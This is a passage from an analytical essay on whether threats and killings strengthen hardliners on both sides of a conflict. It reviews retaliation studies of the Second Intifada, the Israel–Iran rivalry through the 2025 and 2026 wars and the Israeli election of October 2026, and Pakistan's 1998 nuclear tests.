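
Israeli deaths had no clear effect on Palestinian opinion overall. But in an earlier version of the paper, from 2008, Jaeger and colleagues reported some evidence that a faction gained support when it claimed responsibility for Israeli deaths. If so, armed groups had a reason to attack even when they did not expect Israel to yield.

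Violence may still have a lasting effect on young people's political views. Palestinians who were aged 14 to 17 during the First Intifada, which began in 1987, held more radical views years later than their age and background would predict. Those who reached the same age during the Oslo peace negotiations of the 1990s were more moderate. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between districts because the two generations grew up in circumstances that differed in many other ways.

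The comparison between districts detects reactions to nearby deaths better than a change of mood across the whole population. Support for Fatah fell from about 30 to 20 per cent in the first year of the uprising, and Hamas won the parliamentary election of January 2006. The study does not show how far Israeli violence contributed to either. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers listed non-lethal violence, economic factors and international opinion among the influences they had yet to examine.

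### Does violence predict violence?

In *The Cycle of Violence?*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) tested whether each side's attacks followed the other's, using daily deaths from September 2000 to January 2005. Their Granger causality test checked whether recent deaths on one side helped predict deaths on the other, beyond what that other side's own recent deaths predicted. Palestinian deaths rose predictably after Israeli deaths, which suggests that Israel retaliated, but Israeli deaths did not rise predictably after Palestinian deaths. They therefore found no evidence that both sides regularly retaliated against each other.

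Their result is evidence against a simple cycle in which each attack provokes the next, but the contrast between the two sides is less clear than it sounds. They estimated that one Israeli death eventually led to 2.19 Palestinian deaths (standard error 1.15) and that one Palestinian death led to 0.25 Israeli deaths (standard error 0.15). Both estimates are imprecise, with the first about 1.9 standard errors from zero and the second about 1.7.

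Deaths are also a poor measure of Palestinian retaliation, because militants had to get past checkpoints and often failed, while the Israeli army could strike quickly. *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, a 2010 paper by Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, added rocket fire from Gaza to the analysis and extended the period to 2008. Its data covered the deaths of 4,874 Palestinians and 1,062 Israelis, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Rocket fire increased sharply after Israel killed Palestinians. The chance that Palestinians would kill at least one Israeli also rose, but the number they killed did not.

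The statisticians Golan and Rosenblatt objected that the errors in such models are not normally distributed, so the usual significance tests can mislead. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011) answered in *Reply to Golan et al* that a new analysis still showed retaliation by both sides.

Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, reanalysed the original data on deaths alone. Jaeger and Paserman had looked for reactions over the following 14 days, but standard criteria favoured eight, and including too many days can hide a real effect. With eight days, the p-value for Palestinian retaliation (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no retaliation) fell from 0.23 to 0.072. The p-value for Israeli retaliation was 0.027. The Palestinian figure still misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but Asali and colleagues also found retaliation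 by both sides when they used models designed for data in which most days have no deaths.

They also separated a side's first reaction from the exchange that follows. Their "kill ratio" is the number of deaths that one side eventually inflicts for each death it suffers, assuming the other side does not retaliate. The table compares this ratio with estimates that include further retaliation. All the figures come from the 14-day model.

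| | Palestinian deaths per Israeli death | Israeli deaths per Palestinian death |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and Paserman, with further retaliation | 2.19 | 0.25 |
| Asali and colleagues, with further retaliation | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| Asali and colleagues, kill ratio | 1.32 | 0.09 |

The exchange of reprisals nearly doubles the number of Israeli deaths that follow a Palestinian one, but on these figures it also dies out. One Israeli death leads to 1.32 Palestinian deaths, and each of those leads to about 0.09 Israeli deaths, so a full round produces about 0.12 further Israeli deaths. Retaliation alone could keep the violence going only if that number reached 1, so something else must have sustained the uprising for more than four years.

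Israel's reaction also depended on who had attacked. In *Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman found that Palestinian deaths followed Israeli deaths in attacks claimed by groups linked to Fatah, but found no similar pattern after attacks claimed by the radical factions Hamas and Islamic Jihad. They suspect the difference reflects the factions' positions on a two-state settlement. If they are right, Israel responded most predictably to violence from the faction it might have negotiated with.

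Israeli force sometimes reduced attacks. Jaeger and Paserman (2007), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, found that Palestinian violence fell after Israel killed Palestinian leaders, and that fewer Israelis died in the first week after a targeted killing. But the killings may have disrupted planned attacks without making anyone less willing to attack, so the fall doesn't prove deterrence. Force may also have provoked attacks, since rocket fire rose after Palestinian deaths. In the terms of the conflict game, Israeli toughness looks like a strategic complement to Palestinian violence, meaning that Israel gets tougher when Palestinian violence rises. The evidence that Palestinians respond to Israeli force in the same way is stronger when researchers count rockets as well as deaths.

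Israelis and Palestinians can each easily overlook that both sides retaliate. In *An eye for an eye*, a 2010 University of Zurich news release, Nancy Kanwisher suggested that the bias behind Jervis's spiral may lead each side to think it is only responding.

### How much of the loop the studies cover

The third step of the four-step test, in which hardliners gain power from a threat, is the best measured, but only on the Israeli side. Attacks by Palestinian militants win votes for Israel's right. Israeli violence briefly weakened Palestinian moderates without helping Hamas in the polls. These studies do not count how often politicians cited the attacks, so they do not measure the second step.

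The fourth step needs evidence that Palestinian hardliners used the Israeli right's gains to strengthen their own case. Studies of retaliation do not provide this evidence, because they link deaths to later deaths without tracking who held power in between. Berrebi and Klor found that attacks fell under right-wing governments, which is some evidence against the fourth step.

All these data also predate the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, more than were killed there in the whole Second Intifada. The war that followed killed tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza. An estimate of how people react to ten more deaths in a district is a poor guide to how they react to killing on that scale. Gould and Klor's threshold gives some reason to expect Israeli opinion to harden after such an attack, but their data end in 2006.

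Rivalries between states differ from this conflict in ways that affect the voting figures. The Israeli voters who moved furthest to the right had rockets landing near their homes, while most Americans and Soviets never came under fire from each other. Palestinian armed groups also competed for followers, and no single government controlled them, so an attack on Israel could be a bid for support against another faction. A state's leaders can usually order their forces to stop. They also have far more to lose from a war with an equal than Israel had from fighting a much weaker opponent. The Croatian radio study suggests that hostile speech from across a border can shift votes on its own, but the Israeli figures do not show how many votes a threat from a rival state would shift.

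## Israel and Iran

Israel and Iran share no border and have no territorial dispute, and neither openly attacked the other from its own soil until April 2024. For most of the two decades before that, the public in each country knew the enemy through speeches, covert operations and fighting by third parties such as Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran arms. The rivalry therefore shows more about the effect of words than the Israeli voting studies, which mostly measured the effect of attacks. Open war broke out in June 2025 and again in February 2026.

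### Ahmadinejad and Netanyahu

Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidency in June 2005 by campaigning against poverty and corruption rather than Israel. On 26 October he told a conference in Tehran called "A World without Zionism" that the regime occupying Jerusalem must vanish from the page of time. He was quoting Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic. Iran's state broadcaster and the foreign press translated the phrase as a call to wipe Israel "off the map". Scholars still disagree about whether he was threatening an attack or predicting a collapse like the Soviet Union's. In December he called the Holocaust a myth, which made it hard for Israelis to believe he was only predicting a collapse.

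Shimon Peres, the deputy prime minister, was a moderate who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, but he too answered in kind, saying in May 2006 that Iran could also be wiped off the map. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, went further that November. "It's 1938 and Iran is Germany," he told a Jewish audience in Los Angeles, adding that Ahmadinejad was denying the Holocaust while preparing another. Anyone who accepts this comparison must also accept the deterrence model, because it implies that concessions to Iran would encourage aggression, as the concessions to Hitler at Munich did.

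Netanyahu's party, Likud, won 12 of the 120 seats in parliament in March 2006 and 27 in February 2009, when he became prime minister. Between the two elections, Israel fought Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza. Likud gained from both wars, so nobody can say how many of the extra seats it won because of Ahmadinejad.

Israeli intelligence chiefs saw that Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, was useful to Israel abroad. Efraim Halevy, a former head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, called him Israel's "greatest gift" in 2008. When Ahmadinejad claimed re-election in June 2009, the serving head, Meir Dagan, told a parliamentary committee that a victory for the reformist Mir-Hossein Mousavi would have been a bigger problem, because Israel would have found the Iranian danger harder to explain. Mousavi had made a similar argument to Iranians, saying that Ahmadinejad's remarks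 about the Holocaust were harming their country.

### Khamenei's words in Israeli politics

Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader from 1989 to 2026, outranked the president and controlled the armed forces, so his statements were better evidence of policy than the president's. In February 2012 he called Israel a "cancerous tumour" that would be cut out, and promised to help anyone who fought it. In November 2014 his Twitter account published nine questions and answers about eliminating Israel. They proposed a referendum among the land's original inhabitants and their descendants, which would exclude most Jewish immigrants. They also called for armed resistance until the referendum took place.

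Netanyahu cited the tweets in a speech to the US Congress on 3 March 2015, saying that Khamenei was using the newest technology to call for Israel's annihilation. He wanted Congress to oppose the nuclear agreement that President Barack Obama was negotiating with Iran, and he faced an election two weeks later. Likud gained at most a seat or two in polls taken just after the speech. It then won 30 seats, well above the final polls, but Netanyahu had spent the last days of the campaign warning that the right was about to lose power and that Arab citizens were voting "in droves". Those warnings explain a late surge better than the speech does.

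In the next exchange, each side quoted the other. After Iran and six world powers signed the agreement in July 2015, Khamenei said on 9 September that Israelis were claiming to be free of worry about Iran for 25 years. He answered that Israel would not exist in 25 years. On 1 October Netanyahu repeated the prediction to the UN General Assembly and held up a book of Khamenei's statements. In 2017 a clock counting down to Israel's end appeared in Palestine Square in Tehran. In June 2025 Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, listed the clock among the targets Israeli aircraft had hit.

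Neither Netanyahu nor Khamenei needed the exchange to stay in office, since Netanyahu had just won an election and Khamenei held his post for life. Netanyahu also did not get the policy he wanted, because the nuclear agreement survived until the United States left it in 2018.

Netanyahu tried again on 9 September 2019, eight days before another election, when he revealed what he said was a secret Iranian nuclear site. His main opponent, the retired general Benny Gantz, accused him of using security information for propaganda. Netanyahu's Likud finished with 32 seats, one fewer than Gantz's party. A foreign threat moves votes between parties only if voters expect one of them to handle it better, but Gantz also considered Iran dangerous, and few leading Israeli politicians were doves on the issue.

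Israeli hawks also used Iranian elections to support their position, whoever won. When the moderate Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013, Netanyahu called him "a wolf in sheep's clothing". When the hardliner Ebrahim Raisi won in 2021, Naftali Bennett, who had just replaced Netanyahu, called the result a last chance for world powers to wake up before returning to the nuclear agreement. Bennett's statement clearly illustrates the fourth step, in which hardliners cite the rise of their counterparts, but it does not show that Israel helped Raisi rise.

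### Israeli threats in Iranian politics

Iranian hardliners could cite killings as well as speeches. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four scientists connected with the nuclear programme, and Iran blamed Israel. After the last killing, in January 2012, Hossein Shariatmadari, the editor of the hardline newspaper *Kayhan*, asked why Iran did not retaliate and wrote that killing Israeli officials would be easy. In November 2020 assassins used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons. A writer in *Kayhan* proposed an attack on the Israeli port of Haifa that would cause heavy casualties. Within days, despite the government's objections, parliament passed a law ordering higher uranium enrichment.

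Hardliners cited threats as well as killings. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei and not an extremist by Iranian standards, said that Iran would have to change its military doctrine if Israel threatened its existence. That October, while Israel was promising to retaliate for an Iranian missile attack, 39 members of parliament asked the Supreme National Security Council to reconsider the policy of not building nuclear weapons.

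Iranian voters, however, twice chose the candidate who promised to reduce tension. In September 2012 Netanyahu showed the UN a drawing of a bomb and drew a red line on it to mark where he said the world must stop Iran. In March 2013 Khamenei said that if Israel attacked, Iran would destroy Tel Aviv and Haifa. Three months later Rouhani won the presidency in the first round with just over half the vote. Saeed Jalili, the hardliner who had led the nuclear talks, got about 11 per cent. In July 2024, less than three months after Israel and Iran had first struck each other directly, Masoud Pezeshkian beat Jalili in a run-off by 16.4 million votes to 13.5 million.

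These results are strong evidence that threats don't automatically turn a public towards hardliners, but weaker evidence against a loop inside the Iranian state. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, decides who may stand for election, and about half the electorate did not vote in 2024. Voters also have no direct say over the supreme leader or the commanders of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that defends the Islamic system and runs much of Iran's policy in the region. Hardliners can lose a presidential election and keep most of their power, so appointments are a better measure of that power than votes.

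The results also do not show which policy towards Iran worked. Iran faced sanctions as well as threats, and both Rouhani and Pezeshkian blamed confrontation for economic hardship. Israeli and American hawks could conclude that pressure had helped the moderates. Glaser had accepted that pressure might help moderates in this way, but he doubted that the gains could last without restraint from the other side. Rouhani's standing did collapse after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018.

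### What each establishment gained

Trita Parsi, an Iranian-born analyst who has long campaigned for American diplomacy with Iran, traced the enmity to a change in the balance of power. His book *Treacherous Alliance* (2007) draws on interviews with officials in Iran, Israel and the United States. In the 1980s Khomeini was already calling for Israel's elimination, but Israel sold Iran weapons and urged the United States to talk to Iran, because Israel and Iran both feared Iraq. As late as 1987 Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's defence minister, described Iran as a friend. In 1991 the United States defeated Iraq and the Soviet Union collapsed, which left Israel and Iran without a common enemy and with competing hopes for the region.

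Parsi argues that both governments then found the hostility useful. Israeli leaders worried that Washington would need them less after the Cold War, and a dangerous Iran gave the alliance a new purpose. The Iranian threat also helped Rabin and Peres make the case to Israelis for peace with the Palestinians, as a way to settle nearby conflicts before facing a more distant enemy. Iran's leaders governed a mostly Persian and Shia country among mostly Arab and Sunni ones. Opposing Israel let them appeal directly to Arab publics, bypassing Arab governments. When the United States did not invite Iran to the Madrid peace conference of 1991, Tehran increased its support for the Palestinian groups that rejected the talks.

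Haggai Ram, an Israeli historian of Iran, argued in *Iranophobia* (2009) that Israeli fear of Iran went beyond the actual danger and expressed anxieties about what kind of country Israel was becoming. Israelis had admired the Shah's Iran as a fellow outpost of Western modernity. The revolution of 1979 came two years after Likud first won power, with the votes of many religious Jews and Jews from Middle Eastern countries. Ram argued that the secular elite of European descent saw Iran as a warning of what religion might do to Israel. In his account, the later image of Iran as monstrous helped Israelis see themselves as Western and drew attention away from the occupation of Palestinian territory.

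Neither book describes a hardliner feedback loop. Parsi mainly attributes the hostility to the events of 1991, which made it more attractive to both governments at once, while Ram mainly attributes it to domestic causes. Parsi's evidence from the 1980s also limits how much can be blamed on rhetoric. Iranian speeches were as hostile then as later, but Israel mostly ignored them. Such rhetoric became politically useful in Israel only after the strategic situation had changed.

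Both accounts arguably leave out too much of what Iran did. By the 1990s Hezbollah was killing Israeli soldiers in Lebanon with Iranian support, and Argentine prosecutors blamed Iran and Hezbollah for the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, which killed 85 people. These attacks would have given an Israeli government reason to worry even if it had no need for a new enemy.

### The dangers each side could point to

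The Israeli argument rests on Iran's armed allies and its enriched uranium. Before the Gaza war, Hezbollah had an estimated arsenal of well over 100,000 rockets and missiles. Iran also funded and armed Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and supplied the Houthis, who control much of Yemen. Hezbollah began firing on Israel the day after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and about 60,000 Israelis left their homes in the north. By June 2025 Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is far beyond what power stations need and close to weapons grade. With further enrichment, that would be enough for several bombs. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its obligations.

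The Iranian argument rests on the fact that Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, had already killed Iranian scientists and sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. American intelligence still judged in the spring of 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb.

The two arguments are partly about the same events. In April 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant. Two days later Iran announced it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time, and President Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the sabotage. Four years later the resulting stockpile was a main part of Israel's case for war. Rouhani, who was then in his last months in office, was a moderate, so this sequence is better evidence for the ordinary spiral model than for a loop that depends on hardliners.

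### The exchanges of 2024 and the war of June 2025

On 1 April 2024 an Israeli air strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus killed a senior general of the Revolutionary Guard. Iran replied on 13 April with more than 300 drones and missiles, most of which Israel and its partners shot down. Israel answered with a small strike near Isfahan, and both sides then stopped. On 31 July a bomb in Tehran killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh, hours after he had attended Pezeshkian's inauguration. In September Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in Beirut. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October, and Israel bombed Iranian air defences and missile factories on 26 October.

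Israel began a much larger attack on 13 June 2025, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold more nuclear talks. It killed the heads of Iran's armed forces and of the Revolutionary Guard, and several nuclear scientists. On 19 June, after an Iranian missile hit a hospital in Beersheba, Katz used Khamenei's own words as a reason to kill him, saying that a man who openly wanted to destroy Israel could not go on existing. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. The war killed about 30 people in Israel and more than 1,000 in Iran.

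Most Israelis supported the attack. In an Israel Democracy Institute survey during the war, 82 per cent of Jewish respondents backed the decision, while most Arab citizens opposed it. Netanyahu gained less from the attack than its popularity suggests. In a Channel 12 poll just after the ceasefire, Likud rose to 26 seats, but his coalition remained far short of the 61 it needed for a majority. Opposition leaders had also supported the attack, so voters could approve of it without voting for him.

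The war immediately helped Iran's hardliners on one issue, cooperation with the UN inspectors. On 25 June parliament voted without opposition to suspend it, and Pezeshkian put the law into force a week later. But when hardline members of parliament rebuked him for saying in an American interview that talks could resume, he kept his position. Israel had discredited diplomacy by attacking just before a round of talks. Even so, in August Ali Larijani, a conservative who favoured diplomacy and had supported the 2015 agreement, became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, one of the most important security posts in the country.

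### The war that began in February 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces crushed nationwide protests and killed thousands of people. The government was again negotiating with Washington when the next war began. Fighting and truces have alternated since then.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran and kill Ali Khamenei and other leaders. Iran fires on Israel and on American bases and allies, and closes the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. |
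| 8 March | Khamenei's son Mojtaba becomes supreme leader. |
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire begins, with Pakistan as mediator. Israel bombs Lebanon heavily the same day and says the truce does not cover it. |
| Mid-April | Talks in Islamabad fail, and the United States blockades Iranian ports. |
| 21 April | President Donald Trump extends the ceasefire without a time limit. |
| 17 June | Trump and Pezeshkian sign a memorandum that allows 60 days to negotiate a final deal. |
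| 28 June | After new clashes, both sides agree to resume the ceasefire. |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and strikes resume. |
| 2 August | Trump says he has cancelled a planned strike because an agreement is taking shape. |
| 22 September | The American and Iranian negotiators meet in New York. |
| October | Trump considers new attacks. |
| Early December | The two governments have no final settlement, and the crisis in the strait and the American economic campaign continue. |

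Israel was not a party to the June memorandum. It committed Iran to diluting its enriched uranium in return for large-scale economic relief, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump, Iran's president sign deal to end Mideast war* (2026). Iranian officials told their public that signing did not mean trusting the "enemy". ynet's *Trump declares Iran deal complete; Pakistan says ceasefire begins immediately, includes Lebanon* (2026) adds that Tehran had reportedly shelved a strike on Israel after Trump urged restraint, while Israeli officials feared the deal would limit their army in Lebanon. From this point, Washington made the decisions that mattered most to Iran's hardliners, so Israel's influence on them is difficult to isolate.

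### Who gained office in Tehran

Mojtaba Khamenei, 56, has not appeared in public, on video or on audio since the strikes that killed his father and reportedly wounded him. On 11 and 12 August he signed decrees filling the senior posts. Fortune's *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the result as a hard core of generals and clerics with long careers in the system. Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard from the early 1980s until 1997, became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, a post previously held by Larijani, who had died in the war. Ahmad Vahidi, the Guard's acting commander, became its permanent commander.

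Hossein Taeb took over the Basij, the volunteer force that the Guard uses against protesters. He led a crackdown in 2009 and later ran the Guard's intelligence organisation. He lost that post in 2022 after the exposure of an Iranian plot against Israeli targets in Turkey, according to ynet's *Trump promised 'regime change'* (2026). His return is a gain for a hardliner during a foreign war, but it looks more like a response to the January protests and economic discontent than to the foreign threat.

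In Krauss's *Six months on, the Iran war has changed the Middle East* (2026), Barbara Leaf, a former senior American diplomat, said the attackers had hoped for a friendlier government and got a "hardened and very radical regime". Iran's hardliners felt vindicated. They had urged the government for years to show its strength by closing the Strait of Hormuz, and when it did so and survived, they expected a reward. *Iran's rulers survived the war* (2026), a June Reuters report carried by ynet, says they wanted tougher terms in the talks and priority for rearmament.

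Iran's hardliners also had a new argument against diplomacy. Moderates had twice offered talks, and both times Iran was bombed before the talks ended, by Israel in 2025 and by Israel and the United States in 2026. Amirhossein Sabeti, a member of parliament close to the hardline Paydari Front, said that people who had thought talks could prevent war "were deluding themselves" (*Iran's anti-negotiation hardliners turn against President Pezeshkian*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). Whatever one thinks of his conclusion, his argument is hard to answer because its facts are right. In October the Front asked parliament and the security council to begin leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many people took as a call to build a bomb.

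### What Pezeshkian's camp still argues

The hardliners have not fully prevailed. Twelve of the security council's 13 members, including senior figures from the Revolutionary Guard and the army, voted for the April ceasefire. Only Jalili voted against it, according to ynet's *United at the front, divided at home* (2026), another Associated Press report. Pezeshkian had pressed for the ceasefire together with Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and a former commander of the Guard's air force. Ghalibaf's adviser Mehdi Mohammadi called negotiation a tool that "complements military action" and forces real concessions from the enemy.

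Pezeshkian's camp argues that the war is ruining the economy and that Iran should use its military leverage to get a settlement while it can. This case for talks differs from the one Rouhani made in 2013 in that it does not depend on Iranians trusting Washington. Iranian officials told Reuters in June that they feared new protests if living standards did not improve, and a reformist former official said this was one reason Tehran had accepted the deal. eNCA's *'Pragmatists' vs 'hardliners'* (2026) quotes analysts that month who thought factional splits would not be enough on their own to derail the talks.

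The memorandum's failure weakened the moderates. At Ali Khamenei's funeral, mourners greeted Jalili warmly and shouted "Death to the compromiser" at Pezeshkian, and state television cut away from the president's speeches. In July hardliners accused Pezeshkian, Ghalibaf and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, of plotting a "soft coup" while the new leader stayed out of sight, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's far-right accuses Pezeshkian, Ghalibaf, Aragchi of staging coup*. In August the president had to deny that he had resigned, as i24NEWS's *Iran's president rejects resignation claims as internal divisions deepen* (2026) describes. Araghchi's meeting with the American envoy Steve Witkoff in September set off another backlash, described in Sharifi's *Iranian Hard-Liners Up In Arms After Araqchi-Witkoff Meeting In New York*. Hardliners in parliament then filed a motion to impeach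 Araghchi.

Pezeshkian nevertheless remained in office, and in November he claimed that the supreme leader had authorised him to pursue talks with the United States. Radio Farda's *پشت پردهٔ ادعای پزشکیان دربارهٔ اختیارات مذاکره با آمریکا چیست؟*, a Persian-language analysis, considers whether such permission, if he had it, would mean that Mojtaba Khamenei had changed his policy. Both camps have claimed the leader's support throughout the war, but neither can prove it as long as he does not speak in public.

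### The Israeli election of October 2026

By the election of 27 October 2026, Netanyahu had warned Israelis about Iran for two decades and fought it twice. His coalition won 53 seats, down from 64 in 2022. The four main Jewish-led opposition parties won 48, and two Arab-led parties, Ra'am and the Joint List, won 19. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu vs Gadi Eisenkot* explains that Likud came first with 27 seats and that Netanyahu stays prime minister until his opponents agree on a government.

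Netanyahu's leading opponents were no softer on Iran, so voters who wanted a firm policy without him had several parties to choose from. Gadi Eisenkot, whose centrist party Yashar won 21 seats, had directed air strikes on Iranian forces in Syria as military chief of staff. Bennett, who ran on a joint list with the former prime minister Yair Lapid, had argued as prime minister that Israel should strike Iran itself and not only its allies. Avigdor Liberman, leader of the nationalist party Yisrael Beytenu, is a former defence minister.

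The bargaining since then has been mostly about issues other than Iran. In November Eisenkot agreed to give the defence and justice ministries to Liberman's party, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026). Bennett refused to join a minority government that relied on the Joint List. On 3 December six members of Bennett's list said they would negotiate with Eisenkot without him, The Jerusalem Post reported, and critics accused the six of abandoning a promise about military service. Conscription of strictly religious men and cooperation with Arab parties divide these politicians far more than Iran does.

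The election result is evidence against the claim that conflict with Iran kept Netanyahu, Israel's leading hawk, in power, but the conflict may still have helped him. Many voters blamed him for failing to prevent the attack of 7 October 2023, and in late 2023 polls gave Likud fewer than 20 seats. The party recovered while Israel was killing the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah and fighting Iran. A *Maariv* poll put Likud back in first place in August 2024, days after Haniyeh's death. The wars may have rescued his party from collapse without restoring his majority. The Republicans lost both houses of Congress a week after the Israeli vote, partly because the war was unpopular in the United States, where few people felt threatened by Iran and many paid more for fuel.

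### Threats and killings

The first two steps of the four-step test are easy to document for Israel and Iran. Leaders in each country threatened the other, and hardliners in each quoted the threats, often within weeks. The fourth step is also present, in Khamenei's exchange with Netanyahu in 2015 and in Bennett's use of Raisi's election. The evidence for the third step is weak. Before 2024, no Israeli election result can be confidently traced to Iranian statements, and Iranian voters twice moved away from hardliners. The clearest gains for Iranian hardliners were changes in nuclear policy, which followed killings and bombing rather than speeches.

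Killing a state's leaders can strengthen its hardliners in two ways. It is an extreme form of threat, so it may persuade the survivors that the enemy wants to destroy them. It also creates vacancies that more hawkish leaders may fill, even if nobody in the country has changed their mind. In the conflict game, an assassination replaces a player, whereas a threat changes only what a player expects of the rival.

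Both effects appear in Iran, and the second is easier to see. Rezaei, Taeb and Vahidi were hardliners long before the war, so the August appointments do not show that the attack converted anyone. Sascha Bruchmann, an analyst quoted by the Associated Press, called the new leadership "a clique of older senior officers" who had served together for decades. A new leader who is in hiding, probably from assassins, has reason to appoint people he has known for years. The strikes also removed two men who might have acted as restraints. Ali Khamenei had called for Israel's elimination, but he had also issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons and accepted the 2015 agreement, and Larijani had supported talks.

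The vote on the April ceasefire is the best evidence of whether the attack persuaded Iran's leaders that only force would work. The council met after the deaths of Khamenei and many commanders, and if the survivors had been persuaded, Jalili should not have been alone in opposing the ceasefire. By August the leaders were more distrustful, after a second truce had failed and the promised economic relief had not arrived. Broken agreements seem to have strengthened the case against talks more than the original attack did.

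A rival explanation is that hardliners already dominated Iran and the war sped up a change that was under way. Security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, before the war, and the Guardian Council had been excluding moderate candidates for years. But Larijani's appointment in 2025 and Pezeshkian's claim in November 2026 that he had permission to negotiate suggest that the outcome was still open. Israeli hawks can now also quote the Paydari Front's demand that Iran leave the nuclear treaty.

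## India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since Britain left the subcontinent in 1947. Each holds part of the region, and a ceasefire line called the Line of Control separates their troops. India's leading hardliners mostly belong to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that has to win elections. In Pakistan they are mostly army officers. The army has ruled the country directly for more than thirty years in all, and even under civilian governments it has usually controlled policy towards India. Armed groups based in Pakistan fight Indian rule in Kashmir, and the two governments disagree about how far Pakistan's army directs them.

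### Ministers' warnings and Pakistan's nuclear tests

The BJP took office in March 1998 with a manifesto that promised to consider nuclear weapons. In April Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told visiting American officials that a BJP government was likely to be more "aggressive", one of them recalled in an interview for the oral-history association ADST. India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May.

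Within hours of India's tests, Pakistan's leaders told their scientists to prepare one of their own, but they took about two weeks to decide whether to hold it. *Pakistan's Nuclear Testing* (Rizvi, 2001) describes the debate during those weeks. The foreign minister said the question was when to test, not whether, while other ministers urged caution. Many writers wanted to keep the weapons programme but delay a test. They argued that a country with little more than a billion dollars in reserves could not afford sanctions, and that restraint would earn aid and goodwill. The generals favoured a test but were unsure about the timing.

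On 18 May India's home minister, L. K. Advani, said that his country's nuclear capability showed its resolve "to deal firmly and strongly" with Pakistan, according to *Pakistan says India threatening attack Kashmir blames West*, an Associated Press report in the Minnesota Daily. He also hinted at raids across the Line of Control. Another minister, Madan Lal Khurana, said that if Pakistan wanted a fourth war it should name the place and time. Rizvi writes that Pakistan's hawks made full use of such statements and that the moderates began to lose ground.

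On 21 May newspaper editors urged Sharif to test, citing "nuclear blackmail from India". The Islamist party Jamaat-i-Islami threatened street protests if he had not tested by 30 May. The army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, visited the Line of Control and returned convinced that India's stance had shaken his troops. On 25 May he and Sharif agreed to test, and three days later Pakistan exploded five devices. In his televised address, which the Acronym Institute's *South Asia Nuclear Crisis* reprints, Sharif quoted the threat to deal "firmly and strongly" with Pakistan as one of his reasons for testing.

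The first two steps of the four-step test are as clear here as in any of the other conflicts. The timing also supports the third step, since Rizvi dates the decisive shift towards testing to 20 May, two days after Advani spoke. But more changed that week than the ministers' words. The G8 powers criticised India at a summit but did not agree on sanctions. The United States offered to seek the release of F-16 aircraft that Pakistan had already paid for, but neither Washington nor Beijing would guarantee Pakistan's security. Troops were also exchanging more fire in Kashmir.

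India's tests mattered more than anything its ministers said about them. According to the Daily Times, Sharif later said that Pakistan would not have tested if India had not. Pakistani public opinion was less settled than the slogans suggested. In a Gallup Pakistan survey, 70 per cent favoured testing and 30 per cent restraint. Support for restraint rose to 40 per cent when the question mentioned strict sanctions, and to 48 per cent when it mentioned incentives such as cancelled debts. The Indian ministers probably hastened Pakistan's test, but a much better foreign offer might have delayed it.

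Pakistan's hawks may also have cited a threat that did not exist. On the night before the tests, intelligence officers reported that India was about to bomb Pakistan's nuclear sites. India denied this, and no independent source confirmed the report. Some Pakistanis suspected that the army was using the report to stop Sharif from changing his mind.

Others suspected that India had wanted Pakistan to test. The Indian magazine Frontline reported that Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, was believed to have called India's conduct a "sucker punch". Rizvi thinks Indian leaders may have hoped that a Pakistani test would draw some of the criticism away from them. Neither source has direct evidence of such a plan. If it existed, it differed from the strategy of Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur, who alarms a rival to change their own government's policy.

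In India too, opposition leaders criticized Advani's warnings, accusing the government in a parliamentary debate in late May of risking war (Burns 1998). According to Frontline, the tests had greatly improved Sharif's standing in Pakistan because he had defied President Bill Clinton, but Rizvi says the enthusiasm faded within weeks as an economic crisis set in. The fourth step is missing, because Pakistan's tests did not lead to a tougher Indian policy. Nine months later India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus to Lahore to make peace.

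### Lahore, Kargil and the attacks on Parliament and Mumbai

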